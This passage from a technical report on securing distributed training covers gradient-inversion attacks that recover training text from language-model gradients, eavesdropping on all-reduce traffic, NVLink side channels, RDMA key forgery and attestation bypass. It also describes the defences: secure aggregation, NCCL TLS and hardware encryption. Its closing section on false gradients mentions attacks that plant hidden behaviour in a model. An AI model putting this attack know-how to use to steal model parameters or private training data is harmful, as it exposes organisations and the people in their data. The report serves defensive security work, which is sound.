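If the batch has two examples, their gradients add up. If a second input, (1, 5, 0), has a δ of 0.1 for the first output, the first row becomes (1.6, 1.0, 1.0) and its bias gradient becomes 0.6. Dividing the row by the bias gradient now gives about (2.67, 1.67, 1.67), a blend of five parts of the first input and one part of the second. The second output usually gives a different blend. The attacker can no longer read off either input, but each blend narrows down what the inputs can be.

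A language model's gradients can also leak words more directly. The model stores a row of numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word) in an embedding table. Unless the model uses the same table to produce its output, only the rows for tokens in the batch receive a gradient, so the non-zero rows show which tokens the batch contained. Feng, Chegne and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training*, note that freezing the table prevents this leak without making the model less useful.

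### Gradient matching

In 2019, Zhu, Liu and Han, in *Deep Leakage from Gradients*, introduced an attack on whole networks. The attacker needs the model and a captured gradient g. They invent a random input and label, run them through the model and compute the resulting gradient g′. They then adjust the invented data, leaving the model unchanged, to reduce the distance

‖g′ − g‖²

and repeat. Once the two gradients match, the invented data usually resemble the real data. Zhu and colleagues recovered images accurate to the pixel and text accurate to the token.

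Later work on images is more reassuring. In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) point out that the public code for the 2019 attack targeted small, simple networks. They attacked modern image classifiers and three object detectors. All three detectors resisted the attack when participants trained in the usual mode, but one became vulnerable when they trained in a mode meant for running a finished model. They conclude that this kind of attack is improbable against modern, performance-optimised image systems, even with one image per batch.

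That conclusion has two limits. Valadi and colleagues' attacker follows the training procedure and has no separate model trained on similar images, though such a model can make reconstruction much easier. They also didn't test text, where the attacker has an advantage because it can check every token in a finite vocabulary against the gradient but can't check every possible image.

### How much text current attacks recover

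*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) builds on the fact that a layer's weight gradient contains only combinations of the tokens in the batch. DAGER, an attack from 2024, tests each vocabulary token against these combinations and keeps the ones that fit, but the test fails when rounding or added noise makes the fit inexact. TIGER instead adjusts the numbers representing an unknown token until they fit as closely as possible across 15 layers. If the model processes text from left to right, the attack finds one token at a time and uses the earlier ones to find the next.

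*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) addresses gradients that mix several texts. Its attack collects likely tokens, assembles them into candidate sentences and selects the few whose gradients best add up to the captured gradient.

The table shows their results on two language models, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 4 billion. The scores are ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original text the attacker recovers in the right order. A perfect copy scores 100.

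| Attack, model and text | Batch of 4 | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOMP, GPT-J, film reviews of up to 512 tokens | 89.3 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| DAGER, GPT-J, the same reviews | 58.4 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
| SOMP, GPT-J, short sentences | 96.3 | 94.5 | 89.7 |
| TIGER, Gemma 3, 16 tokens per text | 99.1 | 92.2 | not tested |
| TIGER, Gemma 3, the same with slight random noise (standard deviation 0.0001) | 41.6 | 26.7 | not tested |

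Li and Li still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128. The attack also takes little computing power. With the much smaller GPT-2, recovering a batch of 16 reviews took 11 to 22 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

Results depend heavily on the model and the text. Feng and colleagues recovered up to 92.9% of the training data from BERT-type models, which read a whole sentence at once. They kept the attack effective with the embedding table frozen and with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. But when Li and Li tried the same attack on GPT-J, it scored only 0.9 on a batch of 16 film reviews.

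Li and Li found that mixing texts hinders recovery more than length does, and so did Kalikman and colleagues. With slight noise, Kalikman and colleagues scored 91.2 for matching tokens in any order on a single text of 128 tokens, but 39.7 on eight texts of 16 tokens each, also 128 tokens in total. An older attack scored about 20 in many of their tests on another model, possibly just by guessing common words, so low scores may not show real recovery.

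These batches are far smaller than those used to train a large language model from scratch, where one worker may process many thousands of tokens per step. The token test also has a mathematical limit. In a layer that represents each token with 4,096 numbers, blends of 4,096 different tokens can match any token, so the test can't rule any out. Li and Li report that DAGER becomes unstable as it approaches this limit. Gradient inversion is therefore a serious threat to small-batch training on private text, but these results don't show that it works on the largest runs.

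### Compression, noise and partial training

Workers often compress gradients to reduce traffic. This also removes information, but it doesn't reliably protect the training data. When gradients were stored in BF16, a common two-byte number format, the DAGER attack recovered nothing, but Kalikman and colleagues still recovered 94.5% of tokens, down from 99.1%.

Pruning drops the smallest numbers in the gradient. Zhu and colleagues called it the most effective defence that leaves the training setup unchanged, but Feng and colleagues' attack still worked against it. Li and Li acknowledge that severe compression could make their attack discard the right tokens too early.

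Random noise seems more promising. In Kalikman and colleagues' tests, noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 reduced token recovery to 19.4% for a batch of eight, but still left 71.1% of tokens recoverable for a single text. The accuracy of the model they fine-tuned barely changed until the standard deviation exceeded 0.01. That suggests an operator could add enough noise to defeat this attack with little loss of accuracy, at least on a similar task. A stronger attack might need more noise.

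Participants can also train for several steps and send only the total change to their parameters. Li and Li still recovered substantial information from such updates.

Many organisations adapt language models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original model and trains small added matrices. Workers then share far fewer numbers and no gradient for the embedding table. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) shows that, for image models, distorted or noisy pictures can produce the same LoRA gradient as the real picture, so an attacker cannot always tell which picture is real. LoRA therefore makes inversion harder but doesn't rule it out, and *MineGrad* (2026) notes that DAGER also applies to LoRA.

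### What each position can read

Suppose 64 workers each process four texts per step. A parameter server receives each worker's gradient separately, so whoever controls it can attack a gradient computed from only four texts. A worker in ring all-reduce receives the total for all 64 workers, which combines the gradients from 256 texts. In a job with only two workers, though, each can subtract its own gradient from the total to get the other's.

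A ring worker also receives one raw chunk of its neighbour's gradient. With 64 workers this is less than 2% of the gradient, but it may be the part most useful to an attacker. Li and Li's attack starts from a single matrix in the first layer. In GPT-J that matrix has about 17 million parameters, while one sixty-fourth of the gradient has about 94 million. If the chunk covers the early layers, the receiving worker gets the entire matrix. Software that divides the gradient into small pieces before each all-reduce makes each raw chunk smaller.

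A listener on two links can make the same subtraction as two neighbours who pool their data. In the earlier ring, A, B and C held (1,2,3), (4,5,6) and (7,8,9). Someone who taps the link into B and the link out of B sees:

| Number in B's gradient | Into B | Out of B | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 5 | 5 − 1 = 4 |
| Second | nothing yet | 5 | 5 |
| Third | 12 | 18 | 18 − 12 = 6 |

The listener now has B's whole gradient, (4,5,6), and can attack B's batch separately. If the two links are further apart, subtraction gives the combined gradient of the workers between them.

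Encrypting each link stops someone eavesdropping on the network but not a dishonest worker. Lee and colleagues describe how each GPU in an encrypted ring decrypts what arrives, adds its own gradients and encrypts the result for the next GPU. Every worker can therefore still see the sums that pass through it.

Most of these attacks also require the model. Workers have a copy, and a parameter server sends out the parameters at every step. A listener who starts tapping ordinary all-reduce traffic after training has begun sees only gradients and would need to get the parameters elsewhere.

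### What is worth stealing in each setting

In a cluster with one owner, much of the training text may come from public websites, so a thief would gain little by recovering some of it. The parameters are worth more to a thief because they are the finished product. In fully sharded training, every device fetches them over the network at each step. Someone listening on one machine's links can therefore collect nearly a full copy of the model in one step, or of the part that machine works on if the job also splits the model in other ways. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 100 billion parameters takes up 200 GB, which a link carrying 50 GB per second could transfer in four seconds. The thief would still have to store the copy and get it out of the building.

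The optimiser state, usually running averages of past gradients, is also valuable because a thief who has it can continue the training run smoothly. It normally stays on the devices but may cross the network when the job saves its progress or moves to different machines. In *SoK*, a 2025 survey of what machines share during distributed learning, Supeksala, Ranbaduge and colleagues rate gradients as highly exposed because earlier attacks have reconstructed data from them. That rating reflects the risk to training data, which isn't always the owner's main concern.

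Customers in a rented cloud may need to protect both the model and the training data, for example when a hospital or law firm adapts a model to its own records. They are also more likely to use batches small enough for the attacks above to work.

Reading gradients reveals little that is secret in an open run with public training data. The risk is much greater when organisations train a model together because they cannot share their data. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers trained a model to predict whether heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The Swedish privacy authority concluded that an attacker might be able to reconstruct personal information from the shared model weights, and the providers did not extend the pilot. The authority has since become more favourable to such methods, provided that organisations assess the risks.

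### Timing and congestion

Encryption hides the contents of messages but usually not their size or timing. An observer who counts 3.94 GB per step from one of 64 workers in a ring can work back from the formula 2(n−1)d/n to the size of the gradient:

3.94 × 64 / 126 ≈ 2 GB

At two bytes per number, the model has about one billion parameters. The gaps between bursts of traffic also show how long each step takes.

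Customers who share a connection can learn about each other's traffic without tapping it, because heavy use by one slows the others. This applies to shared RDMA network cards and switches as well as to NVLink. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) reports an experiment with programs on two V100 GPUs joined by NVLink. One program created congestion to send a 1 and stayed idle to send a 0. The other read the bits by timing its own transfers, which took about 68,000 clock cycles under congestion and 28,000 without it. Neither program needed special privileges.

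In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) sent about 70,000 bits per second this way, with an error rate of 4.78%. Such a covert channel needs a cooperating program on the victim's side, so its main use is to smuggle data such as passwords out of a machine where the attacker already runs code.

Zhang and colleagues also spied on programs that did not cooperate. NVIDIA's GPUs have counters that record how much data crosses each NVLink connection, including other users' data. They used these counters to identify which of 18 scientific and deep-learning programs was running, with an F1 score of 97.8%. (F1 combines the rates of missed and mistaken identifications, and 100% is perfect.) On Google's cloud, they identified which 3D character a program in a different virtual machine was drawing, with a score above 88%.

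NVIDIA has released a driver update that can restrict access to the counters. But cloud customers can often install older drivers in their own virtual machines, so updating the victim's driver doesn't help if the attacker keeps an older one. Zhang and colleagues tested only P100 and V100 GPUs, which are several generations old, and left newer NVLink hardware for later work. They identified programs and images, but did not recover training examples or parameters from a training job.

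### Secure aggregation with masks

Secure aggregation lets workers compute a sum without showing anyone their individual gradients. In the simplest version, every pair of workers agrees on a secret random number. One worker adds this mask to its gradient and the other subtracts it from its own, so the mask cancels in the sum.

Let A, B and C hold the numbers 1, 4 and 7. They calculate modulo 100, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 100. A and B share the mask 30, A and C share 55, and B and C share 82.

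| Worker | Calculation | Number sent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 + 30 + 55 | 86 |
| B | 4 − 30 + 82 | 56 |
| C | 7 − 55 − 82 = −130 | 70 |

The numbers sent add up to 212, which is 12 modulo 100, the correct sum. Someone who sees A's 86 learns nothing about A's actual value of 1, because for any value A might hold there are masks that give 86. Workers convert fractions in the gradient to whole numbers, mask every number this way, and use new masks at every step. If A reused its masks, an observer could subtract one message from the next and see how A's gradient had changed.

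The method also works in a ring, where the listener on both sides of B would recover only the masked 56, but it fails if a worker drops out. Without C's message, A and B's numbers add to 142, or 42 modulo 100, instead of 5. Practical protocols let the remaining workers reconstruct the missing worker's masks. They also add a second mask to each message, because otherwise a server could pretend that C had dropped out and then unmask C's late message.

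The overhead of pairwise masks grows with the number of workers. Sixty-four workers form 2,016 pairs, and at every step each worker has to generate 63 masks, each as long as its gradient. Each pair can agree on a short secret seed once and expand it into new masks, so most of the overhead is computation. Sharing masks with only a few neighbours reduces this overhead, but it then takes fewer colluding workers to expose a gradient.

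*Privacy-Preserving Coordinated Operation of Multi-Player Industrial Network Using Secure Aggregation* (2026) studies factories that coordinate their energy use. It compares Paillier encryption, which allows encrypted numbers to be added, with masks between neighbours. Once the factories have set up their keys, masking takes one round of messages and Paillier takes three. *NET-SA* (2025) uses programmable network switches to store and combine mask seeds, which reduces traffic between participants and the server.

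Masks hide the individual gradients, but their sum can still reveal data. If 16 workers each contribute one film review, the sum is the gradient of a batch of 16, the size at which Li and Li's attack scored 76.4. Masks also stop a server from checking individual gradients to find false ones. This conflict between hiding gradients and checking them becomes harder to resolve when no server can be trusted.

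### Encrypted all-reduce

Ordinary encryption prevents network switches from adding up gradients, because they cannot read the numbers. *HEAR* (Chrapek, Khalilov and Hoefler, 2023) presents an all-reduce in which switches add the numbers while they are still encrypted. It encrypts them with random numbers that cancel, like the masks above, but each worker needs only two random numbers per value, however many workers take part.

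Suppose A, B and C generate the random numbers 25, 60 and 90 from keys that they agreed on at the start. Each adds its own random number and subtracts the next worker's, except C, which is last and subtracts nothing:

- A sends 1 + 25 − 60 = −34, or 66 modulo 100.
- B sends 4 + 60 − 90 = −26, or 74 modulo 100.
- C sends 7 + 90 = 97.

The switch adds these to get 237, or 37 modulo 100. Only A's 25 remains in the sum, and all the workers know it, so they subtract it and get 12. This keeps the gradients secret from the network, but the workers share keys and have to trust each other.

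HEAR achieved about 80% of normal all-reduce throughput on up to 1,152 processes across 32 machines. In simulations, it made a training step 31% longer for ResNet-152, an image model whose only communication was all-reduce, and 3% longer for GPT-3. Chrapek and colleagues ran the throughput tests on ordinary processors with a 100-gigabit network, so the slowdown on current GPU clusters could differ.

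These calculations are exact for whole numbers, and encryption does not lengthen the messages. Gradients are normally floating-point numbers, which store a value and a scale separately, and the protection is weaker for these. All workers multiply the numbers at a given position by the same random factor, so an observer can still work out the ratio between two workers' values. The method also loses some precision and may require changes to the switches. Converting gradients to whole numbers first avoids these problems but requires rounding.

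HEAR doesn't protect the sum from tampering. If someone adds 5 to an encrypted whole number in transit, the final sum rises by 5 and decryption doesn't reveal the change. Chrapek and colleagues describe authentication tags that would detect it, but these could increase message size by more than 200%, and they know of no such tags for floating-point numbers.

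## How can the links between workers be authenticated and encrypted, and at what cost?

Operators can encrypt most of the links between workers, but no single setting covers them all. TLS protects ordinary TCP connections, network cards can encrypt RDMA traffic over Ethernet, and NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can encrypt the links inside a machine. The slowdown depends mostly on whether dedicated hardware does the encryption. When Lee and colleagues used software to encrypt traffic among four GPUs, each training step of one language model took about 42 times as long.

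### Network isolation and firewalls

A network that only the job's machines can reach protects the links without adding time to a training step, but the collective library has to use that network. NCCL picks a network interface unless the operator names one in NCCL_SOCKET_IFNAME. According to NVIDIA's list of settings, NCCL treats the name as a prefix, so "eth1" also selects eth10 and eth11 if the machine has them. To select only one interface, the operator has to write "=eth1". The setting for RDMA cards works the same way, and "mlx5_1" also selects mlx5_10 to mlx5_19. Omitting the equals sign can therefore send gradients over a network that the operator meant to exclude.

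NCCL normally uses whatever free TCP ports the operating system assigns, so opening a single port in the firewall isn't enough. Operators usually allow all traffic between the job's machines and block everything else. A host firewall can't filter RDMA traffic, because the network card handles it without going through the operating system, so the switches or the cards themselves have to filter it.

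In a rented cloud, isolation does nothing against the provider, whose equipment enforces the boundary.

### Credentials from the launcher

The launcher has a list of the machines in the job, so it is a natural place to start checking identities. Slurm clusters usually rely on MUNGE, a service that attaches a short-lived credential to each request identifying the user who sent it. But all machines in the cluster hold the same MUNGE key, so an intruder with administrator rights on one machine can forge requests from any user.

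These credentials protect the start of a job but not the connections workers open afterwards. To protect those, the launcher can give each worker a secret made for that job. It shouldn't put the secret on the command line, which other users of a Linux machine can normally read. Environment variables are safer, but programs often copy them into logs, and the ShadowRay intruders took database credentials from the settings of running jobs. A file that only the job's user can read avoids both problems.

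PyTorch's launcher can also use etcd for the rendezvous, a separate key-value store that supports TLS and certificates. Afterwards, the workers normally still open a TCPStore, which supports neither.

### TLS on TCP links

TLS starts with a handshake in which the two sides agree on fresh keys and prove that they hold the right secrets. They then encrypt every message and attach an authentication tag, a short code that only someone with the key can compute. If anyone alters a message on the way, the tag no longer matches and the receiver rejects the message.

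Gloo, the collective library that PyTorch normally uses for data in CPU memory, has a TLS option. According to the source file *GlooDeviceFactory.cpp* in PyTorch 2.6.0, the operator turns it on by setting GLOO_DEVICE_TRANSPORT to TCP_TLS and giving each worker a private key, a certificate and the certificate of the authority that signed it. Without this setting, Gloo on Linux uses plain TCP. If the installed PyTorch lacks TLS support, the job stops with an error rather than falling back to plain TCP.

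Each worker can have its own certificate, which in principle lets the others identify it. But Gloo's TLS settings have no list matching certificates to ranks, so they don't stop a worker with a valid certificate from claiming another worker's rank. Gloo's encryption also doesn't cover NCCL, which GPU jobs usually use to send gradients.

In 2026, NCCL gained its own encryption, an optional form of TLS 1.3 described in NVIDIA's *Setup*, a page of the NCCL manual. It probably arrived with version 2.32, because that version's manual lists it in the contents and NVIDIA's *NCCL Release 2.31.2*, the notes on an earlier release, does not mention it.

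NCCL's default build leaves out TLS, so anyone who wants it has to compile NCCL with OpenSSL 3, a widely used encryption library. The application then gives every process the same pre-shared key before the process creates a unique ID or opens any NCCL connection. NCCL uses this key to authenticate each handshake and derives new traffic keys for each connection. If the key is invalid or OpenSSL is missing, NCCL returns an error instead of continuing unencrypted.

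The key has to be a text string of at least 32 bytes that ends with a zero byte. Raw random bytes are a poor choice because about 12% of random 32-byte strings contain a zero byte, and NCCL would treat that byte as the end of the key. A string of 64 random hexadecimal digits avoids this.

With encryption on, an intruder who reads the unique ID from the TCPStore can no longer join the group, because the handshake fails without the key. An intruder who overwrites the ID can still stop the job from starting. The launcher must not pass the key through the TCPStore, where the intruder could read it too.

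### What NCCL's encryption leaves out

NCCL's TLS covers only traffic sent over NCCL's own TCP connections. NVIDIA excludes InfiniBand and other RDMA traffic, NVLink, shared memory, and plugins with their own transport. A job on an InfiniBand cluster could therefore have a valid key and an encrypted start-up while its gradients cross the network unencrypted.

Traffic can bypass TLS without the operator noticing, because NCCL automatically loads a network plugin with a standard file name if one exists and the operator hasn't named another. To keep traffic between machines inside TLS, the operator can set NCCL_NET to "Socket", which forces NCCL to use TCP, but the job then loses the speed of RDMA. Data that moves between GPUs over NVLink or shared memory is unencrypted with either setup.

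NVIDIA gives no measurements of the overhead, but encryption speeds on ordinary processors allow a rough estimate. Lee and colleagues reached 1.82 GB per second with OpenSSL and cite NVIDIA's figure of 4 GB per second for its own software. In the earlier example with 64 workers and a 2 GB gradient, each worker sends 3.94 GB per step. Encrypting that at 4 GB per second takes about one second, and decrypting the same amount of incoming data takes another. A link that carries 50 GB per second could transfer the data in 0.08 seconds. Keeping that link full in one direction would require more than twelve parallel encryption streams. The same processor could easily keep up with the slow connections of an open run.

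The other limitation is that all workers share one key. Suppose workers A, B, C and D are in the same job and an attacker controls D. D holds the key, so it can pass the handshake while posing as B. If D can also redirect network traffic, it can place itself between A and B, complete a handshake with each and alter the sums that pass through. The shared key shows only that a message comes from a member of the job, not which one. Separate keys for each pair of workers, or a certificate tied to each rank, would prevent this impersonation.

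The key also has to stay the same until the job ends, so an expelled worker still knows it. In elastic training, the operator can issue a new key to the remaining workers at each restart.

### Memory keys and partition keys in RDMA

Most large clusters send gradients by RDMA, which NCCL's TLS doesn't protect. When a worker registers a buffer for RDMA, its network card issues a 32-bit memory key that permits access to the buffer. Each write request from a neighbour carries the address, the length and the key, and the receiving card writes the data into memory if the key matches the buffer and allows writing.

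The request must also contain the number of an existing connection and an expected packet number, each 24 bits long. All these values cross the network unencrypted, so an attacker who can capture one packet and send their own can forge the next one. If every value were random, an attacker who can't see the traffic would have to guess 80 bits, which is about 10^24 combinations.

In practice the values were much easier to guess. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) found network cards that numbered their connections in sequence and generated predictable memory keys, and some applications that started their packet numbers at a fixed value. Its attacks used such weaknesses to inject packets into other connections and access memory without permission. *NeVerMore* (Taranov and colleagues, 2022) showed that a user without administrator rights could inject packets into any RDMA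 connection on the same machine's network card.

*NeVerMore* targeted storage systems, and neither study attacked a training job. But NCCL relies on the same kind of addresses and keys, so a forged write could in principle replace a partial sum in a worker's buffer before the worker adds its own numbers. The danger is greatest where several customers share a card or a network.

InfiniBand also has partition keys, which keep groups of machines apart. Each key has 16 bits, of which 15 identify the partition and one distinguishes full members from limited members. Limited members can talk to full members but not to each other. The program that configures the network assigns the keys, and the network cards discard packets from other partitions. This separates customers as long as they can't change that program or the software on the cards. A partition key is not a secret, though, since every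 packet carries it unencrypted and only 32,768 partition numbers exist.

### Encrypting RDMA traffic

Network cards can encrypt RDMA traffic themselves, so the main processor doesn't have to. *sRDMA* (Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2020) proposed this for RDMA in general. The two ends of a connection share a secret key, which the sending card uses to compute an authentication tag for each packet, so a stolen memory key is no longer enough to write to memory. The cards can also encrypt the packets' contents. The researchers built a prototype with programmable network cards.

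Two older standards, MACsec and IPsec, can protect RDMA over Ethernet, but not over native InfiniBand. MACsec encrypts the traffic on each cable separately. A switch decrypts what arrives and encrypts it again for the next cable, so MACsec protects against someone who taps a cable but not someone who controls a switch. IPsec can encrypt data from one network card to the other, so the switches can't read it either.

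NVIDIA's ConnectX-7 cards, which carry up to 400 gigabits per second, have circuits for both MACsec and IPsec. If this hardware keeps up with the link, the remaining overhead is the extra data in each packet. MACsec adds up to 32 bytes and IPsec about 36, which is less than 1% of a packet with 4,096 bytes of data. This percentage is calculated from packet sizes, not measured in a training job, where extra delay at each step could also matter.

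A card that communicates with thousands of others has to manage thousands of keys. With PSP, a protocol that Google published in 2022, the receiving card doesn't have to store them all, because it derives the key for each connection from one secret device key. According to *psp.rst*, a page of the Linux kernel's documentation, the card must not let anyone read the device key, and it usually replaces that key once a day. It keeps the previous key so that existing connections continue to work, and one bit in each packet shows which of the two applies. A training run that lasts for weeks therefore has to renew its connection keys during the run.

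Ultra Ethernet, a family of standards for AI and scientific computing clusters, includes encryption in its transport protocol. Its first full specification appeared in June 2025. Machines that work together form a secure domain and share a domain key, from which they derive the keys that protect their packets. This makes key management practical for a job with many thousands of connections, but any member of the domain can derive the others' keys and pose as them. NCCL's pre-shared key has the same weakness. AMD markets its Pollara 400 network card as ready for Ultra Ethernet, but that doesn't show that anyone trains models with the encryption turned on.

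The clearest evidence that encryption is in routine use comes from cloud providers. According to Amazon's cloud documentation, some types of virtual machine, including several with GPUs, automatically encrypt the traffic between them in hardware without slowing the network. This encryption protects customers from someone who taps a cable but not from Amazon, which manages it.

### Trusted hardware and attestation

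Even when network traffic is encrypted, the host operator can read the data in memory at either end. A trusted execution environment prevents this. Lee and colleagues describe the usual arrangement for GPUs. The training program runs in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the main processor encrypts. The GPU has its own protected area, and its driver runs inside the virtual machine. Only the processor and GPU packages are trusted, so data has to be encrypted whenever it leaves one of them.

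A customer needs evidence that a rented machine really has this protection and runs the right program. Attestation provides it, and it can also deliver the job's key safely:

1. The customer sends the machine a fresh random number.
2. The protected program creates a key pair. The hardware then signs a report with the random number, the program's public key and a hash, a short fingerprint of the software it loaded.
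3. The customer checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer and that the hash matches the approved software.
4. The customer encrypts the job's key, such as NCCL's pre-shared key, with the program's public key and sends it over.

The random number prevents the host operator from replaying an old report. Because only the protected program can decrypt the job's key, a machine with different software can't join. The GPU produces a similar signed report, which the customer must also check.

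This depends on the manufacturer's signing keys staying inside the hardware. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues used equipment costing less than $1,000 to tap the memory modules of servers with Intel and AMD processors. They extracted signing keys, forged attestation reports, and showed that the attack also undermines attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs. It requires physical access to the server, which Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. Cloud providers have physical access to the machines they rent out, and volunteers in an open run have it to their own. Trusted hardware therefore protects well against remote intruders and dishonest administrators who lack physical access, but less well against a determined owner.

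### The measured cost of encrypting traffic between GPUs

Lee and colleagues measured the overhead of encryption when GPUs exchange gradients over untrusted links. They trained six models, two each from the ResNet (images), BERT (text) and GPT-2 (text) families. Each transfer used AES-GCM, a standard method that encrypts the data and adds an authentication tag. GPUs handle the encryption well because they can process many blocks at once, but the tag is harder to compute because each step depends on the result of the previous one.

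At each of the ring's 2(n−1) steps, every GPU encrypts one chunk and decrypts another, and each time it also computes or checks a tag. Counting encryption and decryption alike as one operation, each GPU performs

2 · 2(n−1) = 4(n−1)

operations per all-reduce. During all-gather the numbers no longer change, but a GPU still has to decrypt each finished chunk and encrypt it again, because it shares a different key with each neighbour.

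The table shows how many times longer a training step took with encryption.

| | Two GPUs | Four GPUs | Eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per GPU and all-reduce | 4 | 12 | 28 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.97 | 3.29 | not given |
| GPT-2-Large | 16.78 | 42.36 | not given |
| GPT-2-XL | not given | 41.64 | 81.8 |
| Average of all models | not given | 8.68 | 16 |

The average of 8.68 appears to be a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values. An ordinary average of the six results on four GPUs would be at least 16.

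Going from two GPUs to four triples the number of operations but increases the amount of data each GPU sends by only half. The time spent on encryption also tripled, so most of it was due to the number of operations rather than the amount of data.

Larger models also require more operations. PyTorch collects finished parts of the gradient in buckets and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full, so that communication overlaps with the remaining computation. ResNet-50 needed five all-reduces per step and GPT-2-XL needed 142, which makes 60 and 1,704 operations on four GPUs. This method works well without encryption, where communication took up at most 2.6% of the time for GPT-2-XL. With encryption on two GPUs, security work took up more than 93% of the time for both GPT-2 models.

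### Larger buckets

Sending data in fewer, larger transfers reduces the number of operations. Lee and colleagues tried several bucket sizes with GPT-2-XL on two GPUs. The table shows the overhead of one transfer relative to the default, and the last column shows that figure multiplied by the number of transfers.

| Bucket setting | Size of a transfer | Transfers per step | Cost of one transfer | Total cost |
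|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 44 MB | 145 | 1.00 | 145 |
| 100 MB | 123 MB | 49 | 1.08 | 53 |
| 200 MB | 246 MB | 26 | 1.24 | 32 |
| 400 MB | 430 MB | 9 | 1.60 | 14 |
| 800 MB | 861 MB | 8 | 2.69 | 22 |

Encrypting a transfer almost ten times as large took only 1.6 times as long, so the 400 MB setting reduced total encryption time by 90%. At 800 MB, the tag calculation exceeded what the GPU could do in parallel, and the total time rose again. At 400 MB, a training step with encryption took 1.62 times as long as one without it on two GPUs, and 3.03 times as long on four.

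Some of these figures are inconsistent. Training has to move the same gradient of about 6 GB in every setting, but nine transfers of 430 MB total only 3.9 GB. Lee and colleagues also report that larger buckets made encrypted training on four GPUs 7.31 times faster, which would reduce the slowdown from 41.64 to 5.7, not 3.03. Larger buckets clearly help a great deal, but the exact remaining slowdown is uncertain.

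The GPT-2 results are also close to a worst case, because memory limits restricted each GPU to one text per step, which left little to compute between exchanges. Workers can communicate less often by adding up the gradients from several batches before each exchange. If each GPU processed 16 batches per exchange and the encryption time stayed the same, encryption would add about 2 units of time to a step that normally takes 16, making it about 13% longer. This is an estimate from the 3.03 figure, not a measurement by Lee and colleagues.

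With encryption, tree all-reduce took 1.81 times as long as the ring on average, because a GPU in the middle of the tree has to decrypt data from two others and encrypt the sum for a third while the rest wait. Fully sharded training of GPT-2-XL on two GPUs took only 21% longer with encryption than without, because it used five large exchanges per step.

### How the study applied the encryption

These measurements come from an emulation of NVIDIA's GPU-to-GPU encryption, because NVIDIA had described the protocol but had not released drivers that supported it for several GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. Lee and colleagues wrote GPU programs that performed the same encryption and tag calculations, and ran them around each transfer. They split the tag calculation into many shorter chains, since a single chain would have been unrealistically slow for gradients of up to 6 GB.

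They compared their programs with the real protection on one H100, a GPU of NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Training times differed by at most 16% for the ResNet models and by 1.3% on average for the text models. Because the comparison used a single GPU, it tested the transfers between processor and GPU but not the GPU-to-GPU encryption that caused most of the slowdown.

Hopper customers normally avoid this overhead because Protected PCIe, a mode NVIDIA offers for jobs with several GPUs, treats NVLink as secure and leaves it unencrypted. Lee and colleagues write that this mode loses little speed but works only with a fixed group of eight GPUs. A reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* confirms that the mode doesn't encrypt NVLink. The customer has to trust that nobody has tapped the connections inside the server. That may be acceptable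 in a cluster with one owner, but it leaves the traffic exposed if the customer doesn't trust the cloud provider.

### Encryption in Blackwell hardware

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has encryption circuits in NVLink itself. According to the same forum thread, they work at or near the full speed of the link. One user found that NVLink disappeared when they started a confidential virtual machine with eight GPUs, and a reply said that support would come in a later release. A user later reported that systems with eight B200 GPUs and full NVLink encryption worked with version 590 of the driver.

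If the circuits perform as described, the 4(n−1) operations still happen, but the GPU no longer has to run a separate program for each one. Most of the slowdown that Lee and colleagues measured should then disappear. The thread doesn't give training times with and without encryption, so it doesn't show how much of the slowdown remains. Repeating the GPT-2-XL test on eight B200 GPUs would measure this directly.

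In jobs that span many servers, gradients that leave a protected machine by a route other than NVLink have to pass through the main processor's TEE. Lee and colleagues expect encryption there to become the main bottleneck. At 4 GB per second, the processor would encrypt data far more slowly than the network can carry it. The Trusted I/O standard moves this work into dedicated circuits in the processor and the device, but the GPU TEEs available to Lee and colleagues did not support it. NVIDIA advertises support in Blackwell.

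### False gradients on an authenticated link

None of these controls stops an admitted worker from sending a false gradient. In the earlier ring, A sends 1 to B, and B should add 4 and send 5 to C. If B sends 500, its network card or GPU encrypts that number and attaches a valid tag. C decrypts it, verifies the tag, adds 7 and passes on 507. The encryption has worked correctly, because it guarantees only that C receives what B sent.

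Attestation narrows this gap by showing that B runs the approved training program, which would have added 4. But B's operator may still choose the training examples and can give the program mislabelled ones. A faulty GPU inside the protected area can also compute a wrong gradient, which the program then encrypts and sends as usual.

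## How much damage can a false gradient or an altered sum do?

With plain averaging, one dishonest worker can set the combined gradient to any value if it knows what the other workers send and nothing limits the magnitude of its own gradient. Crude attacks can wreck a training run within a few steps, but they are easy to notice. Attacks that slow training or plant a hidden behaviour may leave the model's error looking normal. An attacker can do the same damage by changing a sum as it passes through a worker, a server or a network switch.

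### Why averaging fails against one worker

Suppose ten workers each send one number, and the nine honest ones send 1. An attacker who controls the tenth can make the average −1 by sending −19, because the ten numbers then add up to −10. The parameter moves about as far as it should have, but in the opposite direction.

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this works against every linear rule. Such a rule multiplies each worker's gradient V_i by a fixed non-zero weight λ_i and adds up the results:

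F = λ_1·V_1 + λ_2·V_2 + … + λ_n·V_n

If worker n wants F to equal some vector U, it sends

V_n = (U − λ_1·V_1 − … − λ_(n−1)·V_(n−1)) / λ_n

When the server multiplies this by λ_n and adds the other terms, everything cancels except U. With ten weights of 1/10 and U = −1, the formula gives −19. Lowering a suspicious worker's weight doesn't help, because the worker can send a larger vector. Setting the weight to zero would help, but the server would first have to know which worker to exclude.

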